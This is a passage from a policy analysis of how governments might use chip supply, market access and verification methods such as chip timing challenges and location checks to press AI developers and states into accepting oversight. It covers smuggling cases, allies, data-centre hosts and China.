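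A target can also get around the controls by smuggling. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, alleging that a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion of servers and that at least $510 million worth went on to China (AP, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). In October they charged a California businessman with smuggling more than $300 million of servers (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling*, 2026). Those servers allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore, which did not need American licences to buy such chips (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*).

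The two alleged schemes total about $810 million over 2023–2025, or roughly a tenth of what Huawei earned from AI chips in 2025 alone. That supports Nvidia's description of diversion as insignificant, but only for the cases investigators found, and nobody knows how many more there are. Even a small number of smuggled chips may matter if they go to the few Chinese developers that train frontier models.

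A few companies still dominate the top of the legal supply chain. Belfield suggested in 2024 that a registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A worldwide registry would now also have to include Huawei. The cost of competing at the frontier has also kept newcomers out. Belfield projected that a single training run could cost $10–100 billion within a decade, and the cluster of chips around ten times as much.

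### What a sponsor can see

The EU could check many of its conditions by reading a candidate's laws, and anyone can see whether two countries have exchanged ambassadors. A government overseeing AI has to find out what is happening inside a data centre. It can detect a large one from satellite images, heat or electricity use, but it cannot tell from these whether the centre is training a dangerous model or serving millions of customers.

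Some proposed methods would reveal a little more. Belfield describes sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspector learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is calculating, which is the more important question, though this limit protects trade secrets. Scholefield and colleagues write that monitoring built into chips needs more research and may require owners to replace or modify chips already in use.

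A chip's location is easier to check. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a server contacts a chip and gets a reply within that time, the chip can be at most about 150 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel there and back. A slower reply is weaker evidence of location, because the network may have delayed it.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the Chip Security Act's requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, although Infobae notes that they never put this in writing. An American research centre concluded in September that having chips report their position was the cheapest of the options in the bill.

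Inspectors who rely on paper records and visits are easier to fool. In the Super Micro case, investigators say the defendants used false documents and set up fake equipment to pass inventory audits. If an auditor can mistake a fake server for a real one, a sponsor will have even more trouble verifying that a developer has tested a model properly. This may be one reason recent chip deals set conditions on where the chips go rather than on how people use them.

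### Which targets the leverage reaches

The argument that leverage is greater over AI than in regional cooperation is that targets depend on their suppliers. Very few companies can make the best chips or train the best models, replacing them would take huge sums and many years, and customers constantly need new supplies. The opposing argument is that this dependence gives sponsors less leverage than it seems to, because the sponsor is often a competitor, its reward can increase the risk that oversight is meant to reduce, and targets can copy the technology, smuggle it or wait. The strength of each argument depends on the kind of target.

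**Home developers.** A home government has more power over its AI developers than the EU had over any candidate for membership, because a candidate could stay outside the EU but a company cannot easily leave the country where its staff, investors and data centres are. Belfield suggests using chips as leverage here too, by letting only companies that accept oversight accumulate enough for frontier training. A government could also make a company that refused testing liable for more of the harm its models cause.

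On 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, another American developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mayer Brown reports that the company called this temporary step "the strongest path to broader availability". The order against Anthropic may have made the company more cooperative, but an executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary process for such releases.

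Whether the government will use its power is more doubtful. Officials who believe the country is racing China will hesitate to delay a model, and agencies that rely on a company's products will hesitate to shut it out. If developers expect the government to back down, they have little reason to accept oversight that slows them. The United States used its power quickly over an immediate security concern, but its main agreement on auditing is still voluntary.

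The sponsor's main leverage over foreign developers is access to its market. The EU can restrict or withdraw a model, which matters a good deal to a company with many European customers but very little to others. Doing so would also deprive European businesses of the model, and Europe has few frontier developers that could supply a replacement. Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict because people who have already downloaded one can keep using it. This leverage is no stronger than the EU's market power in other industries, and the developer's home government may retaliate.

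Allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands need American models and protection, but the United States needs their chipmaking equipment and components, so threats would hurt both sides. Many allies already support joint testing, so a sponsor may only need to share the work or the results. The June order gave allies a reason for caution because it cut off their users along with everyone else. More such orders could encourage allies to develop their own models, which would weaken future American leverage and create more developers to oversee.

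The argument from dependence is strongest for states that want to host data centres and have the money, land and energy, but cannot make advanced chips. They need regular chip deliveries to keep a data centre competitive, and China cannot yet offer a full alternative. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 newest-generation chips in 2026, which United Daily News describes as far short of demand, so it has few to spare for large projects abroad. Liang estimates that this could change in the early 2030s.

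A sponsor that wants oversight in these states would therefore do better to ask for it while they are still building. It could keep some of its influence by releasing chips in stages, or by having a cloud company based in its own territory own and run them. The sponsor would still have to weigh oversight against its other demands, since every promise it seeks of investment or loyalty against China makes the deal less attractive to the host.

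The United States has less leverage over China than the EU had over almost any candidate for membership. China has a large domestic market, its own frontier developers and a government that accepts slower hardware in return for independence. The United States can credibly threaten to withhold chips, but it cannot credibly promise to supply them, because Congress is tightening export controls and American officials have said openly that they want China to remain dependent. Tighter controls may still slow China's progress without persuading it to accept inspections. To persuade it, the United States would have to offer something China wants and cannot easily make for itself, and the most obvious option is verified limits on American AI development.
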